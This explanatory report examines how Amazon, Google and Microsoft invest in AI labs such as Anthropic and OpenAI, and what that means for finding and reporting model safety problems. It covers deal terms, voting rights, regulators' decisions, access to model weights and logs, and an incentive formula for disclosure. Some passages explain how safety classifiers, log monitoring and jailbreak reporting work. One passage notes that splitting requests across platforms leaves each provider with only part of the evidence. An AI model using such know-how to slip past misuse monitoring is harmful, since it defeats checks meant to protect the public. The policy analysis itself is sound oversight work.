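# Cloud providers as investors in AI labs: conflicts of interest in finding and reporting model safety problems

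## What do cloud providers' investments in AI labs consist of?

Cloud providers rent out computing capacity from their own data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest cloud businesses, and all three have also invested in AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Microsoft was the first to do so, in 2019. The two labs that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Labs need far more computing capacity than they can build themselves, while the cloud providers had data centres and cash and wanted good models to sell. In this report, a "cloud investor" is a company that sells computing capacity to a lab and also holds a financial stake in it.

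In June 2026 Amazon told the US government that it had found a way around the protections built into Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, and the model went offline for more than two weeks. Amazon was then one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. It also supplied Anthropic with chips, sold Claude to its own cloud customers, and sold competing models of its own. A long outage would cost Amazon money as a shareholder and might earn it some as a rival. These interests don't show what Amazon's motives were, but anyone assessing whether it judged the flaw correctly and told the right people at the right time has to take them into account.

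That position is a conflict of interest, which means that someone trusted to judge or report a matter stands to gain or lose depending on the answer. The term does not imply misconduct. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest even if all her prescriptions are right.

In this report, a safety finding is evidence that a model can do serious harm, behaves in ways its makers did not intend, or has safeguards that people can get around. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring a lab uses to try to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as instructions for a biological weapon. One common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does this for a whole class of harmful behaviour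 instead of a single answer. A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model with or without the lab's classifiers, so it matters whose machines store them.

### Five roles in one company

A single cloud provider can have five roles in relation to a lab. It is an investor when it owns shares in the lab or has lent it money that can turn into shares. It is a supplier when the lab trains and runs its models on the provider's chips. It is a reseller when it runs the lab's model on its own cloud platform, bills the customers and keeps part of the revenue. A model sold this way is called a hosted model. The provider is a competitor when it trains and sells its own models, as Amazon does with Nova, Google with Gemini and Microsoft with its MAI models. It is a customer when it builds the lab's model into its own products, as Amazon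 does with Claude in its voice assistant Alexa+ and Microsoft does with OpenAI's models in Copilot. A customer that large has commercial reasons to test a model for weaknesses, apart from any concern for the public.

Amazon and Google fill most of these roles towards Anthropic simultaneously. *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters report published by Business Standard, described the two companies as investors, critical suppliers of computing, distributors and direct rivals. The report drew on a copy of Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus that Reuters obtained in September 2026. In the draft, Anthropic conceded that relying on so few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest and adversely affect our access to compute". Anthropic was warning shareholders of a commercial risk, that a supplier who is also a rival might use its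 position against the company, but the same overlap of roles also complicates the handling of a safety finding.

### How a deal works, step by step

Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic is the best documented, because Anthropic had to describe it when it sold shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before such a sale, is dated 26 October 2026. Anthropic amended it on 2 and 17 November, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

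Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023, another $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026, and has promised up to $20 billion more, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Most of the early money was in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, usually at a price agreed in advance. Infobae gives the conversion prices as about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, so each dollar lent at the lower conversion price had become about $40 worth of stock, and each dollar lent at the higher price about $16.

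The conversion terms of Amazon's notes were not public for a long time. Nolan (2026) still described them as undisclosed in a June 2026 Fortune article.

Alongside the investment, the lab commits to buy computing. Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, as Hindustan Times (2026) reported from the S-1. That is more than eight times the cash Amazon had invested. The deal also covers physical capacity. Anthropic's announcement of its May 2026 funding round, posted on the website of the Singaporean state investor GIC, mentions agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts. Anthropic cannot cancel some of its cloud contracts and must pay "regardless of actual usage", according to the filing quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

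This kind of financing is only partly circular, the term critics use because the investor's money comes back to it as revenue. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion from customers in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), so customer revenue could have covered the whole bill. But the arrangement does make the supplier's orders depend on the financial health of a company it partly owns.

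The cloud provider also resells the model. Amazon and Google together handled about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales in 2025, or 47% of its revenue, according to the draft prospectus. Anthropic paid the platforms roughly $351 million in distribution fees, or about 16 cents per dollar of those sales by Reuters' calculation. According to IBTimes Australia's account of the public filing, the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft together had a similar share, about 48%.

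In the last step, the investor marks up its stake when the lab's value rises and books the increase as profit, though no cash has moved. For the third quarter of 2025 alone, Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion from Anthropic. The lab records a loss, because its notes are a debt that it will settle in shares, and the debt grows when the shares become more valuable. CNN Chile reported that Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, of which $94.3 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismissed the comparable loss for the first half of the year as an artefact of the rising share price, and pointed out that the notes had in practice already converted. He is right that the loss is a poor measure of how the business is doing, but it does give an idea of how much value the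 noteholders gained.

Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake differently, recording its share of OpenAI's profits and losses as its own. In the quarter to September 2025, OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. Under this method, an investor's profits do not rise each time the lab's valuation does, whereas Amazon's reported earnings change with Anthropic's valuation.

### The current deals

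The table lists five deals. The Anthropic figures come from its filings and from press reports on them up to the listing. The OpenAI figures come from the companies' announcements and accounts from late 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI has raised money since then, so the stakes in it will have changed.

| Deal | Paid in | Promised further | Stake | Votes and board | Lab's computing commitment | Investor's own models |
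|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic | $13bn | Up to $20bn | 14.7%; 23.8% if all notes convert | Non-voting stock; no director | At least $110.0bn, May 2026 to April 2036 | Nova |
| Google–Anthropic | At least $22bn | Up to $20bn | 13.7% | Non-voting stock; no director | Up to $114.5bn through 2033 | Gemini |
| Microsoft–Anthropic | Part of a $26bn share placement, amount unpublished | Up to $5bn under the 2025 deal, some of it perhaps already paid | Below 5% | No director | $30bn | MAI |
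| Microsoft–OpenAI | $11.6bn by September 2025 | $1.4bn | About 27% in October 2025 | No director; gave up an observer's seat in July 2024 | $250bn | MAI |
| Amazon–OpenAI | $15bn | $35bn, on conditions | Small minority | None announced | $38bn, later raised by $100bn | Nova |

Google's investments are the hardest to date. Infobae dates a $10 billion investment to 2024, but Nolan, writing a few weeks after the commitment, reports that Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, with $10 billion payable at once and $30 billion depending on milestones. Nolan's date is better because it fits the May 2026 funding announcement, which includes $15 billion of earlier commitments from large cloud companies. Amazon accounts for $5 billion of that, and Google's $10 billion would account for the rest. Google then bought another $10 billion of shares privately at the time of the listing, which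 Infobae treats as part of the $30 billion. These two $10 billion investments and the $2 billion from 2023 make up the total in the table.

Microsoft was a late investor in Anthropic, agreeing in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, as Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported. A year later Microsoft bought shares in the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing, alongside Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The prospectus names only Amazon and Google as significant shareholders, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) noted, so Microsoft holds less than the 5% at which Anthropic would have had to name it.

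The table's figure for Google's computing contract, $114.5 billion, comes from the October filing, as reported in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). This is a maximum, while Amazon's $110.0 billion is a minimum, so the two figures do not show which supplier will receive more.

The percentages for Amazon and Google come from the amendment of 17 November, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Anthropic later enlarged the public offer from 825 million shares to about 980 million, so the final stakes are probably a fraction of a percentage point lower. Converting every note would have given Amazon about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8% of the company, but its agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership, and Amazon chose not to waive the cap. Infobae reports that the cap is 12%, even though Amazon's holding is 14.7%.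 Presumably the cap applies to a wider count of shares that includes options and other unexercised claims. Google's cap is 14.99%. Amazon's unconverted notes still gain value when Anthropic does, so the cap limits Amazon's shareholding far more than its financial exposure to Anthropic.

Amazon holds 1.92 billion Anthropic shares, worth about $159 billion at the offer price and about $187 billion at the first day's close, which was roughly $97.17 according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Google's holding was worth about $175 billion at that close. Before the listing, Asianet Newsable put Amazon's stake at around 5% of Amazon's market value, or nearer 9% with all notes converted, and Google's at just under 4% of the value of its parent company, Alphabet. These are large amounts, but neither company would fail without them. Both must keep most of their shares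 for up to a year after the listing, as must any holder of more than 0.5%, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

### Who votes

Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which Anthropic created mainly for what it calls strategic business partners. A Class N share carries the same claim on the company's value as the Class A shares sold to the public, but has no vote "except as otherwise required by law". If Amazon sells a Class N share to an unaffiliated buyer, the share generally converts to Class A and the buyer can vote it.

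Anthropic's founders and a trust, rather than its cloud investors, control the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

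None of Anthropic's seven directors is an executive of Amazon or Google. Anthropic named them all when it announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The other six are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. Some press reports have put Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, on the board, but they appear to be wrong. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carried a Reuters report on the October filing. A cloud investor with a safety finding therefore has no colleague on the board and has to raise the finding as a supplier or customer would.

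Delaware law makes a narrow exception to the no-vote rule by letting holders of a class of stock vote, as a class, on changes to the company's charter that would damage that class's rights. Amazon owns 33.9% of Class N and Google 31.6%, so together they could block or pass such a change. This vote protects their investment but gives them no say over whether Anthropic releases a model or how it tests one.

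Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, a larger stake than Amazon or Google now has in Anthropic. But Microsoft has no board seat, and a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company Microsoft invested in.

### Influence without votes

A company that cannot outvote a lab's founders can still have leverage if the lab would struggle without it, and computing is the clearest example. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had $54.6 billion of computing commitments it could not cancel. Its long-term commitments had passed $417 billion by early 2026, according to the draft prospectus, and the November amendment put the total for purchases and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds between $150 billion and $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount. A lab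 that has planned its next ten years around particular data centres cannot easily fall out with their owners, because late chips would delay its training runs.

However, Anthropic has spread its orders across many suppliers. It runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD, and moves work to whichever chips run it best. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, which is more than its minimum commitment to Amazon and over a much shorter period. No single cloud investor could shut Anthropic down by slowing deliveries, but one could hurt it badly for a few months. That may be enough of a threat when rival labs release new models every few weeks, though there is no public evidence that any cloud investor has made one.

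Distribution is a second source of leverage. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through platforms whose owners sell competing models and decide how prominently to offer each one. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic presented this as a strength because the cloud companies' sales forces gave it a reach that it thought any one company would struggle to copy. But a lab would also find it very hard to replace a sales channel that it could not build itself. Large businesses often buy Claude through an existing cloud contract, which makes them primarily customers of Amazon or Google.

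The prospect of further funding gives Amazon and Google less influence over Anthropic than it once did. Each has promised up to $20 billion more, some of it subject to conditions. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found in Amazon's quarterly report a credit line for Anthropic that expires thirty months after a public listing, which would be in May 2029. The credit becomes available as Amazon meets its own targets for delivering computing, so the faster Amazon delivers, the more Anthropic can borrow. In 2023, when Anthropic had little revenue, terms of this kind could have decided whether it survived. By 30 September 2026, it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments against $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year, and the listing then raised tens of billions more. For the next year or so, Anthropic can risk displeasing an investor, at least one whose influence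 comes only from money.

### The UK merger decisions

Whether holdings like these amount to control is also a legal question. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, considered it for three of the partnerships in 2024 and 2025 to decide whether it had the power to investigate them.

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can investigate a "relevant merger situation", which must meet two conditions. First, two businesses must have ceased to be distinct, which happens when one gains a controlling interest in the other, control of its policy in practice, or the ability to influence that policy materially. The last of these, called material influence, does not require a majority of shares or, necessarily, any votes. Second, the deal must be big enough in the UK. At the time of the Anthropic decisions, this meant that either the target had UK turnover above £70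 million, or the two businesses together supplied at least a quarter of some good or service in the UK and the deal had increased that share. Parliament has since raised the turnover figure to £100 million and added a further test for very large companies.

In September 2024, the CMA found that Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not qualify for merger review because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was below 25%. It therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic has since had worldwide revenue of $33.2 billion in nine months, and would need to earn only about 0.4% of that in Britain to pass even the higher turnover threshold that now applies. A review of Amazon's 2026 investments would almost certainly have to address the question of material influence.

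In November 2024, the CMA concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic through their partnership, so the partnership did not qualify for investigation. The decision concerned Google's position at that time, before the April 2026 commitment and the share purchase at the listing.

The CMA's review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI took the longest. The CMA asked for comments in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had publicly backed him. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. A new merger situation would have required Microsoft to move from material influence to control in practice, and the CMA found that it had not, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing. The CMA therefore did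 not open a merger investigation, although it accepted that Microsoft could sway OpenAI's commercial policy without a majority or a board seat.

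## What can a cloud investor learn about a lab's models that outsiders cannot?

A cloud investor can know far more about a lab's models than the public does, even without a vote or a board seat. It may have a licence to the models, run them on its own machines, keep logs of customers' prompts, and have engineers working alongside the lab's. Any of these could lead to a safety finding. It is harder to establish how often they do, because most of the public evidence is contract terms and technical documentation, which describe what an investor can do but rarely what its staff have done.

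### The Federal Trade Commission's study

The most detailed evidence comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents and written answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders covered the agreements and side letters, the subjects and dates of regular meetings, and any governance rights, such as board seats.

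*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the FTC's technology staff, found that the partnerships gave the cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that other companies might not have. This information included the models themselves, the methods for developing them, confidential chip designs, the labs' finances, and figures on customers' usage and revenue. The companies shared it through emails, meetings between teams and exchanges of employees. The report drew on company documents up to September 2024 and public information up to January 2025.

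The study was about competition, so its findings on safety are indirect. The staff removed most company names to protect trade secrets, so a typical finding is that "at least one" cloud partner had some kind of access, and readers usually can't tell which. The companies have renegotiated their deals since then, and the study predates Amazon's investment in OpenAI and Microsoft's in Anthropic. The study is therefore good evidence of what deals like these can allow, but weaker evidence of what any particular investor can see today.

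### Rights to models and research

Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's technology are the clearest public example of access by contract. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that it would have rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. These include models built after artificial general intelligence (AGI) is achieved, which roughly means AI that can do most work as well as people can. The announcement mentions "appropriate safety guardrails" for those later models but does not describe them.

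The two companies last amended the agreement in April 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's products still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need.

The October terms covered research separately, defining it as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and systems. They gave models meant only for internal use as an example. Microsoft's rights to this research would last through 2030 or until an independent panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. The definition excluded model weights, model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft kept its rights to those as well.

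The April announcement does not mention research rights. These may be unchanged, but the companies could have rewritten them when they removed the link to AGI from another part of the deal. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 however far its technology advances. Microsoft's right to OpenAI's models is therefore well documented, but it is uncertain whether Microsoft still has the right to see unreleased research models.

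A company with the weights and the fine-tuning code can run safety tests that ordinary customers cannot. It can switch off the classifiers, train the model to stop refusing, and then measure what the model can do. An outside researcher has to work through the service the lab sells, where a blocked answer reveals little about what the model would otherwise have written. Research rights could also give the company access to models the lab has not released, perhaps because it considers them dangerous.

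Neither announcement describes Microsoft running such tests, and a licence to a model does not automatically include the lab's own test results. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the company's rights as very broad in a November 2023 interview quoted by the FTC staff, saying that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

Microsoft is probably not alone in this. The staff found that "multiple" partnerships gave the cloud provider access to core technologies such as models, training methods and source code, in some cases with rights to test or commercialise them. The study covered only three partnerships, so those giving this access must include at least one of Anthropic's. One cloud provider also had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

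### Shared engineers and chips

A cloud investor can learn some things through employees who work with the lab. FTC staff found that at least one partnership allowed employees to join teams at the other company, where they might develop products together and spend most of their working time. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. Another document described an interest in having senior engineers and data scientists help the partner with fine-tuning, model training and research into new architectures.

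During fine-tuning, labs do much of the work of teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. An engineer who helps with it might see early versions that refuse too few of these requests, or learn which kinds of prompt still get past the model's refusals. One cloud provider wrote internally that its partnership would help it learn the "art" of refining and reinforcing models of this kind. That is close to safety work, although the provider's stated aim was to build better products. The staff's findings don't include a case of an embedded engineer reporting a safety finding back to the provider, and confidentiality agreements would presumably restrict what such an engineer could repeat.

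Cloud investors also learn about a lab's models by designing chips with the lab. Amazon's chip designers at Annapurna Labs work with Anthropic on future versions of Trainium, and Microsoft and OpenAI are collaborating on chips too. The lab tests the designs and explains what its models need, so the chip designer learns how the lab's workloads behave and how much capacity the lab expects to need. One cloud provider described its partnership in an internal document as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

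A supplier with that information could know about an upcoming, unusually large training run well before the lab announced a model. This would help governments decide which models to test next. But data on speed and memory use won't show whether the finished model helps people write malware, so chip work is probably the least useful of these channels for finding a flaw in a model's behaviour.

### Who can read a hosted model

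On at least some platforms, hosting puts the model itself on the cloud provider's machines. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells hosted models through a platform called Bedrock and describes the arrangement in *Data protection*. AWS keeps one deployment account for each lab in each region where Bedrock operates. After the lab delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the lab's software for running and training it and puts the copy in that account. The Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts, and the lab cannot enter them, so it cannot read the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's answers.

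Amazon therefore has a working copy of Claude under its own control, though this doesn't establish that its employees can read the weights. AWS calls Bedrock's security model "zero operator access", meaning that it is designed to prevent AWS staff from seeing customers' data, with exceptions for detecting abuse. This protects customers' text, but AWS makes no matching promise about the lab's weights in its pages on data protection, data retention and abuse detection. Its contracts with labs may well forbid inspecting the weights, and there is no public evidence that Amazon has inspected them.

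The prompts and answers are easier to trace, because data protection law calls for a named "processor", the company that handles data on a customer's behalf. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud provider is the processor on Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud offers one version of Claude managed by Google and another managed by Anthropic, and each company is the processor for the version it manages. Anthropic is also the processor for Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product from Bedrock, and for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models.

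Foundry differs from Bedrock in another way. Meyer (2026), in *Clarification Need*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, cited Microsoft's documentation as showing that Anthropic manages the infrastructure Claude runs on there, while Microsoft handles identity, billing and the interface. If that is right, Microsoft can sell Claude without having the weights or processing the conversations. Its position with OpenAI is nearly the opposite, because it has a licence to OpenAI's models. A cloud company can therefore know a lot about one lab's models and little about another's, even when it has invested in both labs and sells both labs' models.

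Cloud providers also collect usage statistics, such as which models customers choose and how heavily they use them. The FTC staff noted that a platform can gather them for every lab it hosts, including those it has not invested in. At least one provider compared use of its own models with use of other companies' models and used the comparison to make business decisions. These statistics could show an odd surge in traffic, but someone would still have to read the text to find out whether the surge was an attack.

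### Misuse the lab cannot see

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Someone preparing a cyberattack could ask for one harmless-looking piece at a time over several days, and a classifier that checks each request separately might pass them all. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives this as the reason for a special rule on its Fable and Mythos models. On every platform, prompts and answers must by default be kept for at least 30 days so that safety systems can look for patterns.

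Anthropic originally planned to review Bedrock customers' use of Fable 5 itself. When the model launched on 9 June 2026, customers could use it only if they agreed to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and let staff review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that earlier Claude models on Bedrock had never required this. AWS told customers that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

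Customers objected to the rule. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's whole value was its neutral position between companies and model providers. A German user called the rule a deal breaker. A healthcare customer pointed out that it had the legal agreement needed to share patient data with AWS, but had none with Anthropic through Bedrock. Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to cut off access to the model because of the government's order.

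AWS has since turned the arrangement round. In AWS's *Data retention*, it describes the old data-sharing setting as a legacy option that no longer sends anything to a lab. Customers now agree to a review by AWS instead. How much text AWS keeps depends on the model, as it explains in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*:

- For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it. AWS staff may read what a classifier flags.
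- For OpenAI's models, apart from a few whose weights OpenAI has published, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically.
- For older Claude models such as Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing.

AWS does not share any of this text with the labs.

As a result, Amazon, which competes with Anthropic and owns part of it, can see misuse of Fable 5 on Bedrock that Anthropic cannot. Suppose a new jailbreak spreads among Bedrock customers and a classifier flags some of the attempts. AWS reviewers could read the prompts and work out the method. Anthropic would learn of it only if AWS or a customer reported it, or if someone tried the same thing on a service that Anthropic monitors. An attacker who divided the work between Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own service would leave each company with only part of the evidence.

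How serious this gap is depends on what AWS tells Anthropic privately. AWS could describe a jailbreak, or count the accounts that tried it, without handing over any customer's text. Its documentation doesn't mention such reports, but two companies this closely tied may well have a channel for them. Anthropic also runs real-time classifiers on all traffic to these models, including traffic from customers with special privacy terms. These can block a dangerous request on Bedrock even though Anthropic never reads it, but they do little to help Anthropic understand attacks that get past them.

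The gap also has a legitimate cause, which is that hospitals and banks did not want to share their data with one more company. Amazon had good reason to satisfy them whether or not it wanted to know more than Anthropic did. Customers' privacy conflicts with the lab's ability to monitor its model, and would do so no matter who owned either company.

For a while, neither company will have logs to study from some large customers, because AWS's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme exempts eligible customers from retention until 31 December 2026. After that, the programme is meant to let customers keep the monitoring data in storage they control, while automated checks continue.

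AWS's abuse-detection page mentions reporting to an outside body in only one case. If AWS detects apparent child sexual abuse material, it may report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or another authority. The page describes no comparable route for reporting a new jailbreak or signs that someone is using a model to prepare a cyberattack.

### What investors hear from the lab

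An investor can also learn things from the lab itself, most directly through the board. A board observer attends meetings and normally receives the papers but cannot vote, and a lab's board would expect to hear about a serious safety problem or a dispute over releasing a model. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until July 2024. According to the FTC staff, a company spokesperson said at the time that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, and that regular stakeholder meetings would help ensure "stronger collaboration across safety and security". Few other public statements mention safety as a subject for investor meetings, and this one doesn't reveal what the participants discuss.

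Before that, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest. A director in that position has to keep each company's secrets from the other, but he still knows them when he makes decisions for either company.

FTC staff found that the information investors received was mostly commercial. One cloud provider received weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its partner, and at least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance information. Anthropic has since disclosed its revenue and losses in its S-1, so some of this information no longer gives its investors an advantage.

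Two other terms could matter more for safety. At least one partnership gave the cloud provider advance notice of important decisions, which could include a decision to delay or withdraw a model. And at least one lab could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, so it had to deliver the finished model early enough for the provider to prepare the launch. The provider's staff might then have been able to test the model before its release, but whether the contract allowed this is not public.

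### Early access: Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a better documented case of early access, though its members did not have to be investors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a selected group access to a model called Mythos, which it withheld from the public. Mythos could find previously unknown software flaws and combine them into a working attack without much human help. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that the programme began with 12 launch partners, all US technology or financial companies whose systems run important infrastructure. Amazon and Microsoft were among them. Anthropic then added about 40 more US software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

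The partners got access to Mythos so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before criminals with similar tools found them. They were not asked to test the model's safeguards. But a security team that spends weeks using a model to look for flaws learns a good deal about what the model can do, including where it performs better or worse than its maker claims.

Partners with the next version, Mythos 5, could learn more. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the same day (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it. Someone with access to both could send each the same request and see what Fable 5's safeguards block. This would help them judge a jailbreak, which is serious if it makes Fable 5 produce something that otherwise only Mythos 5 will produce,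 and much less serious if it produces only what much weaker models already offer. Amazon could probably make this comparison, but this is unconfirmed because Anthropic has not published a list of the partners that received Mythos 5.

Early access was exclusive only briefly. Anthropic later gave the US government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, which the administration approved. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Banks and telephone companies could also be members, so the programme alone gave cloud investors no advantage over other partners. However, Amazon could combine what it learned there with what it could see in Bedrock's logs.

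The finding that took Fable 5 offline may not have required any of this privileged access. Amazon's researchers were testing the version that Anthropic had just started selling to the public, and a capable outsider with a paid account might have found the same jailbreak. Unlike most outsiders, though, Amazon had a large security staff and a chief executive who could raise the matter with the White House.

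In the same June announcement, Anthropic gave independent researchers a formal way to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, through a programme on HackerOne, a website where people report security flaws to companies. These researchers do not get the logs or the weights. The government has more access than they do. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. Anthropic also promised to give government partners earlier access to its most capable models and to notify them of significant jailbreaks.

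### Who knows what

In the table, "documented" means that a company, a government agency or the press has publicly described the access. "Possible" means that the arrangement would allow the access but no public evidence confirms it.

| Information | Lab | Cloud investor | Independent researcher | Government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a commercial model | Has them | Documented: Amazon holds a copy of Claude for Bedrock, and Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models. Possible: staff inspect the weights | None, unless the lab publishes them | Possible: access during tests | None, unless the lab publishes them |
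| Fable 5 prompts and answers on Bedrock | No access to retained text | Documented: AWS keeps them for up to 30 days and may read flagged ones | Own conversations only | Possible: through a legal demand | Own conversations only |
| Prompts and answers on Anthropic's own service | Documented: kept for at least 30 days for Fable and Mythos models | No documented access | Own conversations only | Possible: through a legal demand | Own conversations only |
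| Models not yet released | Full access | Documented: Microsoft's October 2025 right to OpenAI's internal models, now of uncertain status. Possible: through embedded engineers or launch preparations | Possible: by invitation | Documented: Anthropic has promised early access | None |
| Models with fewer safeguards | Full access | Documented: Amazon and Microsoft had Mythos from April 2026. Possible: Amazon also had Mythos 5 | Possible: through a Glasswing partner | Possible: during tests | None |
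| The lab's own safety test results | Full access | Possible: through meetings, shared staff or research rights | What the lab publishes | Documented: Anthropic has promised to report significant jailbreaks. Possible: fuller results | What the lab publishes |
| Future computing needs | Full access | Documented: through chip design and supply planning | What filings and announcements contain | Possible: through official requests | What filings and announcements contain |

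## What does a cloud investor gain or lose by reporting a safety problem?

A cloud investor with this kind of access must decide whether to look for safety problems in the lab's models and, if it finds one, whether to tell the lab, a government or the public. Telling the lab has little downside, but the lab may do nothing. A government can force a fix, but it can also take the model off the market. A public report warns everyone who relies on the model, but it also reveals the flaw to attackers who didn't know about it.

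Bad news about a lab's model reduces a cloud investor's cloud sales and the value of its shares in the lab, but can also send customers to the investor's own models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that cloud providers might favour their own products in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing. A provider that can do this is well placed to gain from a rival's safety problem. Depending on which interest is largest, a cloud investor could profit from keeping quiet about a serious flaw or from exaggerating a minor one.

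### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, although the lab's value is close to the $965 billion that Nolan gave for Anthropic in June 2026. Suppose that a lab is worth $900 billion and a cloud investor owns 10% of it. The investor's researchers find a way around a model's safeguards. If the investor reports this publicly:

- The lab's value falls by 1%, or $9 billion, and the investor's share of that loss is $0.9 billion.
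- The investor loses $0.1 billion of profit on cloud sales of the model.
- Its own models gain $0.2 billion from customers who switch.

The report therefore costs the investor $0.8 billion. If the investor stays silent and someone uses the flaw in an attack, it would lose $20 billion through its stake, its customers and the damage to its own systems. If a report would have prevented the attack, reporting has the lower expected cost when the chance of an attack is above 4% ($0.8 billion divided by $20 billion).

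In general, reporting pays when

p > (s × V × d + m − r) / A

where p is the chance of an attack if the investor stays silent, s is its stake, V is the lab's value, d is the fraction by which a report lowers that value, m is the lost cloud profit, r is the gain to the investor's own models and A is its loss from an attack.

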